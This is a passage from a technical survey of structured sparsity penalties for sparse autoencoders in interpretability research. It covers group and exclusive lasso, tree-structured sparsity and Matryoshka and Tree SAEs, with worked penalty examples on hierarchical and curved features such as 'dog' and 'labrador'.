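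The clearest example is in the image classifier InceptionV1, which has neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. Earlier researchers had found that SAE latents fill the gaps between these neurons, but each latent still covers only a small range of orientations. One Grassmannian block stayed active at every orientation. As a synthetic curve turned through 360°, the block's output traced a closed path that combined several frequencies:

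- A component that repeats once per turn accounted for 59% of the variance.
- A component that repeats twice accounted for 18%. It can't distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180°, which may explain why some curve neurons respond to both.
- A component that repeats three times accounted for 12%.

To check that the block had not created the higher frequencies, Fel and colleagues gave it an input with only the first frequency plus an equal amount of noise. The second and third components then accounted for 0.04% each.

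Orientation is continuous and the experimenters controlled it, so this result is stronger evidence for a curved feature than the weekday ring. It also shows why small blocks can split a feature that depends on a single variable. Each frequency takes two dimensions, so a block needs six to hold the first three.

Fel and colleagues found a block in DINOv3 that tracked the amount of sunlight on a rendered object, for all 12 objects they tried. But they suspect that block sparsity would fit language poorly if applied directly, much as flat sparsity fits curved features poorly.

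### A failed attempt to learn groups

After the paper on circles, a member of Engels's team worked with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann on SAEs that would learn such groups directly. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes their three months of mostly unsuccessful work. They grouped ReLU latents in pairs, used the group lasso penalty, and started with artificial data containing 1,600 ellipses in 200 dimensions, with about 16 active at a time.

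At first, each pair learned two copies of the same atom. This lowered the penalty because splitting a coefficient of 1 equally between two copies reduces the pair's length from 1 to √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. Adding a loss term that kept the atoms in each pair perpendicular solved the problem, but several pairs still covered the same ellipse, and the team never fixed this.

They also found that training did not correct a bad grouping. When they shuffled the atoms and resumed training, the SAE could not rearrange them into the right pairs. Two atoms lower the penalty once they are in the same group, but the penalty does not bring them together if they start in different ones. They tried to learn the groups by giving each latent a position in a small space, where latents that fired together attracted each other. In simple tests, this worked when different groups never occurred together. When they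 did, the occasional attraction between groups distorted the whole arrangement.

On layer 7 of GPT-2, the grouped SAE explained slightly more variance than a ReLU SAE at the same sparsity, and the latents in many pairs had related meanings. But the planes they spanned showed little interesting structure. Both SAEs needed many latents to represent the circles of months and weekdays, though the grouped latents tended to fire on several neighbouring months instead of one. An open question in the post is whether such groups are multidimensional features or correlated one-dimensional ones.

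### What could explain the disagreement

The extra groups are most likely due to the sign of the coefficients. Two ReLU latents can only reach the wedge between their atoms, so covering a whole ellipse takes at least two pairs. A block of two atoms with signed coefficients covers the entire plane. Fel and colleagues found that signed coefficients also helped an earlier method that groups latents, though they introduced them at the same time as selecting blocks by length. Together, the two changes raised the method's score on the artificial data from 0.71 to 0.85.

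The penalty on the length of the coefficients explains the duplicated atoms, because duplicates reduce it. Dalili and Mahdavi select blocks without this penalty, so duplicates give no advantage, and the Grassmannian design forbids them. Fel and colleagues' group lasso design does penalise length. It did well on artificial data but used the fewest dimensions per block on DINOv3, so it may have a milder version of the same problem.

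Gating is a less convincing explanation. TopK groups worked especially badly in the experiments with negative results, but Dalili and Mahdavi also selected the top blocks, on the same layer of the same model, and got better results. They used blocks of six atoms instead of two, allowed negative coefficients, and added an auxiliary loss to train inactive latents. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

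The artificial datasets also differed in difficulty. The estimate from the group lasso section, kb + k ln(G/k), leaves out constants. It puts the number of dimensions needed for recovery at about 106 of the 200 available for the 1,600 ellipses, and about 21 of 128 for Fel and colleagues' data. By this estimate, the ellipses were much closer to the limit of what any method could recover. An ordinary SAE explained only about half of their variance.

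Finally, the studies measured success differently. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* counted it as a failure when several groups represented one circle. Dalili and Mahdavi found eight blocks in Mistral 7B that responded to month names, compared with 77 latents in an ordinary SAE, and focused on the one block that contained the whole ring. Repeating the ellipse experiment with signed coefficients as the only change would help separate these explanations.

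### Groups known in advance

Sometimes the groups come from the data. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models such as CLIP, which gives an image and its caption similar activations. SAEs trained on these activations tend to learn a split dictionary, in which most latents fire only for images or only for text.

A group in their method contains the two coefficients of a single latent, zᵢ for the image and wᵢ for its caption, instead of several atoms. The penalty is

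Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²).

If the image and caption each activate one latent with a coefficient of 1, the penalty is 2 when the latents differ and 1.41 when they are the same. The penalty therefore favors using the same latents for both. Kaushik and colleagues combine it with random masking across the two kinds of input. They report more shared latents, fewer dead ones and better performance on tasks that connect images or audio with text.

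They also prove that a split dictionary is avoidable. If paired activations are similar and a split dictionary codes them exactly with K active atoms, another dictionary codes them with K + 1 active atoms, and the codes in each pair have a positive inner product. But the new dictionary may need one extra atom for every pair in the data, so the theorem does not show that a dictionary of practical size exists.

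This method doesn't have to find the groups because the captions come with the images. We can learn little from it about whether features have several dimensions, since each latent still has a single atom.

### Finding the groups after training

Bhalla and colleagues train an ordinary SAE and group its latents afterwards. They record whether each latent i is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

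p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ).

The terms hᵢ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents tend to fire together, or to exclude each other, once the model has accounted for the other latents. The couplings among a feature's latents should be positive if the feature is captured and negative if it is shattered. Because the method uses both signs, it can group latents that rarely fire together, which Rosenblum and colleagues' merging rule cannot do.

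In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint firing separated the three sets best. Cosine similarity between atoms failed to separate them, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find circular features. When applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

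Bhalla and colleagues consider this a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the couplings less clear. Negative couplings can also arise without a curved feature. Dog breeds, for example, exclude one another, but Engels and colleagues would count them as separate features. The couplings can show which latents are alternatives to each other, but deciding whether those latents form a continuous shape takes further tests, such as those Gupta and colleagues ran on weekdays.

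## Exclusive lasso and competition within groups

The group lasso performs badly when the members of a group are alternatives, such as breeds of dog or days of the week. The exclusive lasso makes them compete instead. *Exclusive Lasso for Multi-task Feature Selection* (Zhou, Jin and Hoi, 2010) gave the method this name and used it to categorise documents. *Sparsity and persistence* (Kowalski and Torrésani, 2009) had already applied the same penalty to audio signals as the "elitist lasso".

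### Three penalties on two codes

The exclusive lasso minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + (λ/2) Σ_g ‖z_g‖₁²,

where z_g again holds the coefficients of group g. For a group of two, the squared norm is

(|z₁| + |z₂|)² = z₁² + z₂² + 2|z₁||z₂|.

The last term is nonzero only when both atoms are active, and it causes the competition. The penalty has no such term for atoms in different groups.

Suppose there are two groups of two atoms. One code activates both atoms of the first group, and the other activates one atom in each group. Leaving out λ and the factor of ½, the penalties are:

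| Code | Lasso | Group lasso | Exclusive lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The lasso penalises the codes equally, the group lasso favours keeping the activity in one group, and the exclusive lasso favours spreading it across groups.

Competition within groups suits features that are alternatives to each other, but not features in a hierarchy. If "dog" and "labrador" share a group, the exclusive penalty for a labrador is 4 with the faithful code and 2 with the merged atom. Merging therefore halves the penalty, a larger reduction than under the ordinary lasso. If the two are in separate groups, the penalty favours partial absorption, as the squared term of the elastic net does.

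### Some activity in every group

Suppose the atoms are perpendicular and the best fit without a penalty is β. Kowalski and Torrésani show that the exclusive lasso moves every coefficient in a group towards zero by the same threshold τ, and sets those smaller than τ to zero. If M coefficients survive and their sizes in β add up to s, the threshold is

τ = λs/(1 + λM).

With λ = 1, the group (3, 1) has a threshold of 1.5 and becomes (1.5, 0), while (3, 2) becomes (1.33, 0.33). In a group of two, the smaller coefficient survives if it is more than λ/(1 + λ) times the larger, which is half when λ = 1. Because only the ratio matters, (0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.15, 0), while the ordinary lasso with λ = 1 would set both coefficients to zero.

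The largest coefficient in a group always survives, because τ is smaller than the average size of the surviving coefficients. This is the main problem with using the penalty on network activations, where most groups should be inactive. For example, a token unrelated to weekdays would still activate a weekday latent.

Overlapping atoms do not solve the problem. The optimality conditions in Campbell and Allen (2015), *Within Group Variable Selection through the Exclusive Lasso*, imply that a group is inactive only if all its atoms are exactly perpendicular to the reconstruction error. With the 4,096 groups of six that Dalili and Mahdavi used on GPT-2, almost every activation would have at least 4,096 active latents, compared with 120 in their block method. Requiring nonnegative coefficients would also let a group be inactive when none of its atoms has a positive inner product with the error,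 but if the signs were random, this would happen in only one group out of 64.

Campbell and Allen wanted every group to have active members. In one of their applications, a chemical sample contains 33 known molecules, and each molecule's signal can appear at any of 11 positions. Those 11 positions form a group, and the task is to pick one for each molecule. An SAE would need to combine the exclusive penalty with a method that turns off whole groups, such as TopK.

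### Guarantees for selection within groups

Obozinski and Bach showed that the exclusive lasso is the tightest convex relaxation of selecting exactly one variable per group, but its solutions can still select more than one. For example, if two perpendicular atoms in a group fit equally well, as in β = (1, 1), both keep nonzero coefficients however large λ is.

Campbell and Allen prove that the exclusive lasso's predictions converge to the true ones as the number of measurements grows. They assume a linear model with Gaussian noise, bounded measurements, and a bound on the penalty of the true coefficients. The estimated coefficients also converge to the true ones if the variables' covariance matrix has no eigenvalue near zero. Neither result guarantees that the method selects the right variables. In sparse coding, the measurements are the dimensions of the activation, so their number is fixed.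 The error bound includes a term that grows with the square of the number of groups, so with thousands of groups in 768 dimensions it is too loose to be informative.

*Exclusive Group Lasso for Structured Variable Selection* (Gregoratti, Mestre and Buelga, 2021) extends the theory to recovery of the support and signs, also in the limit of many measurements. The paper notes that exclusive sparsity is harder to exploit than group sparsity, which can be explained by counting the possible supports. Specifying 40 of 4,096 atoms takes about 321 bits if any 40 are allowed, and about 267 if the atoms are divided into 40 groups and one is chosen from each. In the earlier example of group sparsity, the block structure reduced 1,089 bits to 179. Even correct exclusive groups would therefore make recovery only slightly easier.

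In simulations, Campbell and Allen used 100 measurements and 100 variables in five groups, with one true variable per group. When the variables were strongly correlated both within and between groups, the lasso found an average of 2.16 of the five true variables and the exclusive lasso found 2.18. They had set λ large enough to leave one variable per group. A large λ shrinks all the coefficients, so the residual stays close to the original signal. This weakens explaining away, and each group tends to keep the variable that matches the signal best on its own. Using a smaller λ and then keeping the largest coefficient in each group raised the average to 3.76. Every group contained a true variable, so the simulations did not test how the method handles groups without one.

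### Lateral inhibition

Neurons in the cortex can suppress their neighbours, which neuroscientists call lateral inhibition. Gregor, Szlam and LeCun (2011), in *Structured sparse coding via lateral inhibition*, built this into sparse coding by minimising

‖x − Dz‖² + Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ|zᵢ||zⱼ|,

where Sᵢⱼ sets the penalty for activating atoms i and j together, and Sᵢᵢ = 0. Each atom then has its own ℓ1 penalty, whose strength is proportional to Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ|zⱼ|. Unlike explaining away, this penalty can also make perpendicular atoms compete.

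If Sᵢⱼ is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the penalty is the exclusive lasso without its squares zᵢ². It does not shrink the coefficient of an atom that is active alone in its group. But the problem is no longer convex. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a penalty of 0, while the code halfway between them has a penalty of 0.5. With the squares included, all three have a penalty of 1. A solver can therefore settle on a suboptimal code. In one test, exhaustive search found the best codes that contained no forbidden pairs. Their objective value averaged 20.58, compared with 21.67 for the solver's codes under the strongest inhibition.

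This penalty can set whole groups to zero if S also contains inhibition between groups. However, as with the exclusive lasso, doubling the activation doubles the code, so neither method has a fixed threshold below which it treats a signal as noise.

Gregor and colleagues can also learn S. They fix the total inhibition for each atom and move it away from pairs that are often active together. They trained a model this way on photographs of faces, with atoms that each covered a small part of the picture. When they used S to generate new arrangements of atoms, facial features appeared in plausible places.

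Learning S would avoid guessing which latents are alternatives, but the rule could treat unrelated latents as alternatives if they are rare. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens fire together on only about one token in a million. Unlike the Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues used to group latents, the rule does not correct for how often each latent fires. Gregor and colleagues also point out that the usual recovery theorems do not apply to their learned dictionaries.

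### The squared penalty inside the ordinary SAE

The ordinary ℓ1 objective already contains an exclusive lasso penalty, although the groups are not groups of latents. Dorrell shows that, with nonnegative codes, it has the same solutions, up to scaling, as minimising

the average of ‖x − Dz − c‖², plus (λ/N) Σᵢ (‖dᵢ‖² + Tᵢ²).

Here N is the number of inputs, dᵢ is atom i (which can now have any length), and Tᵢ is the total activity of latent i over the dataset. Tᵢ² is the exclusive lasso penalty for a group that contains latent i's activity on every input.

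The two objectives are equivalent because multiplying an atom by a number and dividing its latent's activity by the same number leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Suppose an atom has length 1 and its latent has a total activity of 100. The penalty is 1 + 100² = 10,001. Making the atom ten times longer and the activity ten times smaller reduces the penalty to 10² + 10² = 200, its lowest possible value. This is twice the original activity, so the minimized penalty is again proportional to the ℓ1 norm.

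The squared term therefore does not explain why latents exclude one another. Its groups would make inputs compete for a latent, and rescaling the atom cancels that competition. Rescaling also removes the pressure for every group to have some activity, so a latent can stay inactive on the whole dataset.

Fixing the atoms' lengths while keeping the squared term would produce real competition. The penalty would discourage latents that fire on many inputs and encourage the SAE to use every latent. But dividing a latent's total activity T equally between two copies would halve the penalty, from T² to 2(T/2)² = T²/2, so this change would probably increase feature splitting.

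### Image regions that compete for a latent

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) uses an exclusive penalty in SAEs for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An ordinary SAE latent for a park bench may also fire on grass. To discourage this, the method divides each image into 20 regions, using the model's attention and the distance between patches. The penalty makes regions of the same image compete for each latent.

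The SAE uses TopK with 256 active latents and codes both image patches and text tokens, but the new penalties apply only to image patches. They depend on whether a latent is active, not how strongly, so rescaling atoms cannot reduce them. If a latent is active on n patches of a region, its score for that region is √n. Leaving out constant factors, the loss adds two terms:

- The exclusive term adds up a latent's scores over all regions and squares the sum. Sixteen active patches have a penalty of 16 if they are all in one region and 64 if they are spread equally over four.
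- The group term adds up the scores without squaring them. If one latent covers all 16 patches of a region, the penalty is 4. If 16 latents cover one patch each, it is 16.

The exclusive term equals 16 in both examples given for the group term, so it does not encourage a latent to cover a whole region. The ablation is consistent with this. Alignment measures the overlap between a latent's active patches and the best-matching region, and consistency measures how similar the active latents are across patches of the same region.

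| Added terms | Alignment | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive term produces all of the gain in alignment but greatly reduces consistency. The group term restores some of that consistency, but not to the level of the ordinary SAE.

In the main experiments, the structured SAE explained more than 99% of the variance with 180 to 215 active latents instead of 256. Alignment at layer 15 rose from 0.516 to 0.594. However, the alignment score divides images into regions the same way the training penalty does, so one would expect some improvement even if the regions did not match real concepts.

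Liao and colleagues also report a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the inputs that activate a latent are to one another. The image score rose at all four layers tested for latents that respond to both images and text, but the score fell at three of the four layers for latents that respond only to images. The structured SAE also had more image-only latents and fewer that respond to both. The table combines both kinds of latent, weighted by how common they are.

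| Layer | Image-only latents, ordinary | Image-only latents, structured | Combined image score, ordinary | Combined image score, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.8% | 26.3% | 0.507 | 0.538 |
| 10 | 18.5% | 50.2% | 0.498 | 0.489 |
| 15 | 27.2% | 58.1% | 0.488 | 0.473 |
| 20 | 27.2% | 42.3% | 0.484 | 0.481 |

The combined score improved only at layer 5. The reported gain in agreement between images and text depends on which latents are counted. At layer 15, the share of image-and-text latents whose two explanations agreed rose from 32.2% to 34.8%, but these agreeing latents fell from about 22% to 14% of all interpretable latents.

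### No test on text

None of these papers applies an exclusive penalty to the latents of a text-only language model. Liao and colleagues' method does not transfer directly, because text has no obvious counterpart to image regions. If sentences competed for each latent, the penalty would discourage latents that should stay active throughout a document, such as those for its topic or language.

Competition among latents would be easier to try on groups of known alternatives, such as weekdays, using TopK to keep unused groups inactive. But flat sparsity already turns hierarchies into mutually exclusive latents, and an exclusive penalty would strengthen this tendency. For a curved feature such as colour, the penalty would also favour a separate latent for each part of the curve over a few latents that together reconstruct the whole curve.

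## Tree-structured sparsity and hierarchical features

Tree-structured sparsity does the opposite of the exclusive lasso, because it requires the "dog" latent to be active whenever the "labrador" latent is. Dorrell's condition rules out this pattern for an optimal flat dictionary.

### The ancestor rule and its penalty

Tree-structured sparsity arranges the atoms in a tree, or in a forest of several trees. It requires that if zⱼ ≠ 0, then zₖ ≠ 0 for every ancestor k of atom j. Equivalently, if an atom is inactive, all its descendants are inactive.

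Zhao, Rocha and Yu (2009), in *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection*, turned this rule into a penalty for regression. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, used the penalty to learn dictionaries. Each atom j has a group gⱼ that contains j and all its descendants, and the penalty is

Ω(z) = Σⱼ ωⱼ‖z_gⱼ‖.

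The weights ωⱼ are often all 1. The norm is either the Euclidean length (ℓ2) or the largest absolute value in the group (ℓ∞). For a parent p with one child c, the groups are {p, c} and {c}, so the ℓ2 version is

√(z_p² + z_c²) + |z_c|.

The penalty per unit of activation is 1 for the parent alone and 2 for the child alone. But once the child is active at strength 1, a small parent coefficient z_p adds only about z_p²/2 to the penalty. The parent therefore becomes active too, unless its inner product with the reconstruction error is exactly zero. Zhao and colleagues prove this for larger hierarchies, provided the norm within groups is not ℓ1. With ℓ1, the penalty is |z_p| + 2|z_c|, a weighted lasso that can leave the parent at zero.

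Jenatton and colleagues point out that when codes are nonnegative, a child can be active while its parent is zero. This happens if the best coefficient for the parent is negative, because the nonnegativity constraint then holds it at zero. Most SAEs have nonnegative codes, so adding the tree-structured penalty to their loss would not guarantee a hierarchy.

### Shrinking from the leaves to the root

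Overlapping groups usually make the shrinkage step difficult because each coefficient is subject to several group penalties at once. Jenatton and colleagues prove that when the groups form a tree, one pass over them from the leaves to the root gives the exact solution. With the ℓ2 norm, each step is the group lasso's shrinkage step with threshold λω_g, applied to coefficients that earlier steps may already have shrunk.

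The order works because a later step for a larger group multiplies every coefficient in the smaller group by the same factor. The smaller group keeps its direction, so the amount already removed from it is still correct. With ℓ∞, each step instead shrinks the largest coefficients to a common magnitude until it has removed a total of λω_g.

The table applies both versions and the ordinary lasso to a parent and its child, with λ = 0.5.

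| Best fit without a penalty (parent, child) | Lasso | Tree, ℓ2 | Tree, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.72, 1.08) | (1, 1) |
| (0.1, 2) | (0, 1.5) | (0.07, 1.00) | (0.1, 1) |
| (2, 0.4) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |

In the second row, the lasso drops the weak parent and keeps the child, which breaks the rule. Both tree penalties keep the parent, but they shrink the child about twice as much as the lasso does.

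The ℓ2 pass takes time proportional to the number of atoms. On an image with 262,144 coefficients it took 0.013 seconds, though flat shrinkage was seven to eight times faster. The step becomes harder when groups overlap without forming a tree, according to *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011).

### Dog and labrador in a tree

Suppose again that "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular unit vectors a and b, and that a labrador token has the activation a + b. This time the labrador atom is a child of the dog atom. Let it lean towards its parent by s, so that it is proportional to b + sa. Scaled to length one, it has the coefficient √(1 + s²), and the dog atom has the coefficient 1 − s. The reconstruction is exact for every s, so only the penalty matters:

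| Code for a labrador | Flat ℓ1 | Tree, ℓ2 | Tree, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lean (s = 0) | 2 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Partial lean (s = 0.3) | 1.74 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| Merged atom as the child (s = 1) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Merged atom as a separate root | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The flat ℓ1 penalty drives s to 1, which is full absorption. The ℓ2 tree penalty is lowest near s = 0.3, so the dog latent still fires on labradors, at about 70% of its proper strength. The ℓ∞ version keeps s at 0. Its penalty on the larger group depends only on the largest coefficient, which is the child's, so reducing the parent's coefficient does not lower the penalty.

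This protection holds only if the child is at least as strong as its parent. If the activation is 2a + b, the ℓ∞ penalty falls as s increases to 0.75, at which point the dog coefficient has dropped from 2 to 1.25.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. A merged atom with no parent belongs to only one group, so its penalty is lower than that of any code that uses the tree. The penalty depends on an atom's position, and when the atoms are learned, any concept can end up in any position. Limiting the number of roots would help, because not every breed could then have its own root. But the hierarchy is only sure to be preserved if the tree is correct and the labrador atom cannot move from its position.

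A wrong tree also causes errors. If the tree places "labrador" under "dog", a strict rule would activate "dog" even when the "labrador" atom represented the Canadian region. Avoiding this would require a second labrador atom elsewhere in the tree.

### Experiments with trees chosen in advance

Zhao and colleagues tested the penalty on regressions with ten variables and their 45 pairwise products. A product could enter the model only after both its variables, so each product had two parents. When the products had no effect, the ℓ∞ version of the penalty had an error of 1.47, compared with 3.37 for the lasso. When the products had very strong effects, the ℓ∞ version did worse than the lasso, with an error of 26.1 compared with 11.5. The ℓ2 version's error in that case was 12.0, only slightly above the lasso's.

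This could be a problem for language models, where specific features can be much stronger than general ones. In the first-letter study by Chanin and colleagues, the latent for "short" fired about five times as strongly as the main latent for the letter S. The ℓ∞ penalty protects a parent best when its child is strong, but it also performed worst in the regressions when the child was very strong.

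Jenatton and colleagues first used trees with wavelets, a fixed dictionary of patterns at several scales. An edge tends to produce large coefficients at the same place at every scale, so coarse coefficients are natural parents for fine ones. The researchers took 12 standard images with pixel values from 0 to 255 and added noise with a standard deviation of 25. Denoising with the ℓ2 tree penalty gave a squared error a little over a fifth lower than with ℓ1.

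They then learned dictionaries from 50,000 image patches of 8 × 8 pixels and used them to fill in missing pixels. The tree lowered the error from 19.3 to 18.6 with half of the pixels missing and from 72.1 to 65.9 with 90% missing, so it helped more when fewer pixels were available. In an example trained on larger patches, atoms near the root often had coarse patterns, and those near the leaves had fine ones.

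The method also produced a readable hierarchy of 13 topics from 1,714 papers presented at the machine learning conference NIPS, with common function words at the root and subfields such as neuroscience and optimization below. But flat and tree-structured codes did about equally well at distinguishing posts about atheism from posts about religion, and a classifier using the raw word counts did better than either.

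In all these experiments, the shape of the tree was fixed before training, and Jenatton and colleagues note that the learned atoms have to fit it. Atoms that form a neat tree, or neat blocks, are therefore weak evidence that the data have that structure.

### Fewer measurements for a known tree

In theory, knowing the tree also reduces the number of measurements needed to recover a signal. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) studies signals with N coefficients, K of them nonzero, observed only through random weighted sums. Standard recovery needs on the order of K log(N/K) sums. If the nonzero coefficients form a connected subtree that includes the root of a wavelet tree, on the order of K sums are enough, however long the signal is.

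Their algorithm changes one step of a greedy solver, keeping the best subtree instead of the K largest coefficients. As with blocks, the guarantee improves because fewer supports are possible. A binary tree has at most 4ᴷ subtrees with K nodes that include the root. For 4,096 atoms with 40 active, specifying such a subtree takes at most 71 bits, compared with 321 for an arbitrary support.

Concepts probably form wider and shallower trees, which save less. For example, 4,096 atoms could consist of 64 general atoms with 63 specific ones under each. I calculate that specifying 40 active atoms would then take about 213 bits. The theorem also assumes a known tree and random measurements, and a learned dictionary provides neither.

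Real signals are rarely exactly tree-sparse. Baraniuk and colleagues extend their theory to signals that a small subtree approximates well, but *Quantitative recovery conditions for tree-based compressed sensing* (2016) points out that the extension requires a nesting property that rooted trees lack. Analysing typical Gaussian noise instead of the worst case makes approximate signals easier to handle. Handling them matters for network activations because even the best available dictionaries still leave large errors.

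### Training general latents without specific ones

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, encourage a hierarchy without specifying a tree. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several lengths m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ. The loss adds up the error of reconstructing the activation from the first m₁ latents, from the first m₂, and so on:

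Σᵢ ‖x − D₁:ₘᵢ z₁:ₘᵢ − c‖².

Early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, which favours general features. The post *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent for female words that stops firing on the name "Lily" once a separate "Lily" latent exists. If training sometimes leaves out the "Lily" latent, the general latent has to fire on the name too.

The same thing happens with "dog" and "labrador" if only the dog latent is in the first set. On a labrador, that set leaves a squared error of 1 + s², while the full set reconstructs the activation exactly for any s. The total squared error is lowest at s = 0, where it is 1, and full absorption would raise it to 2.

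Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents in five nested sets on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table compares it with a BatchTopK SAE. Both have an average of 40 active latents.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE greatly reduced absorption with a small loss in reconstruction, although training took about 50% longer. It was also better at isolating individual concepts, and its latents were about as interpretable as those of BatchTopK.

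A word's first letter is a very general feature, so its latents probably appear in the first set. The last set adds 34,816 latents, more than half of the total. If a parent and its child are both in the last set, the loss always trains them together, and the incentive to merge them is as strong as in an ordinary SAE. Results also vary between models, since Dalili and Mahdavi's main comparison on GPT-2 found much more absorption in every flat SAE, including Matryoshka.

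Training general latents alone can also distort them. If one dog in ten is a labrador, the best single atom for all dogs leans about 6° from "dog" towards "labrador". Dorrell predicts this distortion when a dictionary leaves out a child feature. With several breeds, the dog atom would lean towards all of them, and each breed's atom would have to cancel what the other breeds contribute to the dog atom.

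*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found a pattern like this on artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. The Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption, but it gave sibling atoms negative cosine similarities that the true features did not have. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the relations between siblings but merged children with their parents.

Other comparisons are mixed. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested SAEs reconstruct better than ordinary SAEs cut down to smaller sizes, but that the ordinary ones are more interpretable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents appear across training runs or sparsity levels.

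### Different penalties for different groups

In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren also aim to prevent absorption without fixing a tree in advance. Their exponentially weighted SAE divides the latents into five groups, and the sparsity penalty decreases by a constant factor from each group to the next.

As in the elastic net example, penalising "labrador" more heavily than "dog" would weaken absorption, so this design should help if general latents end up in the groups with lighter penalties. Training should encourage this, because a lighter penalty reduces the loss most for latents that fire often. But a general latent in a heavily penalised group would be absorbed even more readily than under flat ℓ1.

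These weights affect how general a latent is likely to be, but they don't link "labrador" to "dog". Matryoshka SAEs don't record such links either, so anyone who wants a tree has to reconstruct it after training.

### A matching pursuit encoder

*From Flat to Hierarchical* changes the encoder instead of the penalty. Its matching pursuit SAE picks atoms one at a time, like orthogonal matching pursuit, but does not refit the coefficients of earlier atoms. After each step, the remainder of the input is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so the next atom tends to add something new. This suits a hierarchy whose levels are perpendicular to each other. The paper proves that the remainder is perpendicular only to the latest atom, but in practice it was often nearly perpendicular to all earlier ones.

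On the artificial hierarchy, this SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the relations between siblings, as long as the siblings were not too similar. It also explained more variance than the other designs at similar sparsity on four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2. Its atoms overlapped more overall than those of other SAEs, but the atoms it used together overlapped less. Coherence would describe such a dictionary poorly, because it measures the overlap between the two most similar atoms even if they are never active together.

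This procedure can still select a merged atom. For the activation a + b, the merged atom has the largest inner product, so the encoder would choose it and finish in one step. Merging has little benefit when there are few features and enough steps, but in a language model the encoder has to represent many features in a limited number of steps, so saving one is valuable.

### An SAE with an explicit tree

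*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the ancestor rule into the encoder. It divides the latents into layers and assigns each latent a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A latent with a parent can fire only if its parent fires. The reconstruction loss is the Matryoshka loss, with the first layer as the first set, the first two layers as the second, and so on.

With the gate alone, the dog latent could fire at 0.01 on a labrador, just enough to let a nearly merged labrador latent fire. The layered loss discourages this because the dog latent has to help reconstruct labradors before the labrador latent is available. Neither the gate nor the layered loss prevents a merged latent from having no parent, which the tree penalty also allows.

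A fixed assignment would leave many latents dead, since a child cannot fire if its parent never does. Cao and colleagues therefore reassign dead children during training. For each parent, they add up the reconstruction loss on the inputs where it fires, then distribute children so that the smallest share of loss per child is as large as possible. For example, if two parents have totals of 12 and 5 and there are three children, the first parent gets two children with shares of 6 each, and the second gets one with a share of 5.

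In one four-layer model, about 8% of third-layer latents were dead without reassignment, and almost none were with it. Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a weakness of the design and suggest a softer gate. Reassignment is also based on the loss rather than on meaning, so it does not ensure that a child ends up under the right concept.

One study compared TopK, Matryoshka, Tree and matching pursuit SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, mostly with 24,576 latents. The matching pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction, followed by the Tree SAE. The Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar rates of absorption and splitting, both lower than TopK's. The matching pursuit SAE had higher rates than TopK, as one would expect if merged atoms save steps.

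A tree can improve reconstruction even though it only restricts which latents can fire together, probably because the gate helps the encoder. A child's activity depends on its parent's as well as on its own score, so the encoder can make decisions that a one-pass ReLU encoder cannot. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) also reports that building a hierarchy into the SAE improved both reconstruction and interpretability.

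### Firing together does not make a parent

Researchers often look for parent and child latents in a trained SAE by checking which latents fire together. If the dog latent is active on nearly every token where the Labrador latent is active, they treat "dog" as the parent. Cao and colleagues call this activation coverage and show that it can pair unrelated latents.

One of their examples is a latent that fired on 20% of test tokens and had no clear meaning. Its atom lay close to the direction in which activations vary most. Most of the interpretable, less frequent latents fired only when this one did, so it looked like their parent. Another latent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Coverage gave it a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those words too.

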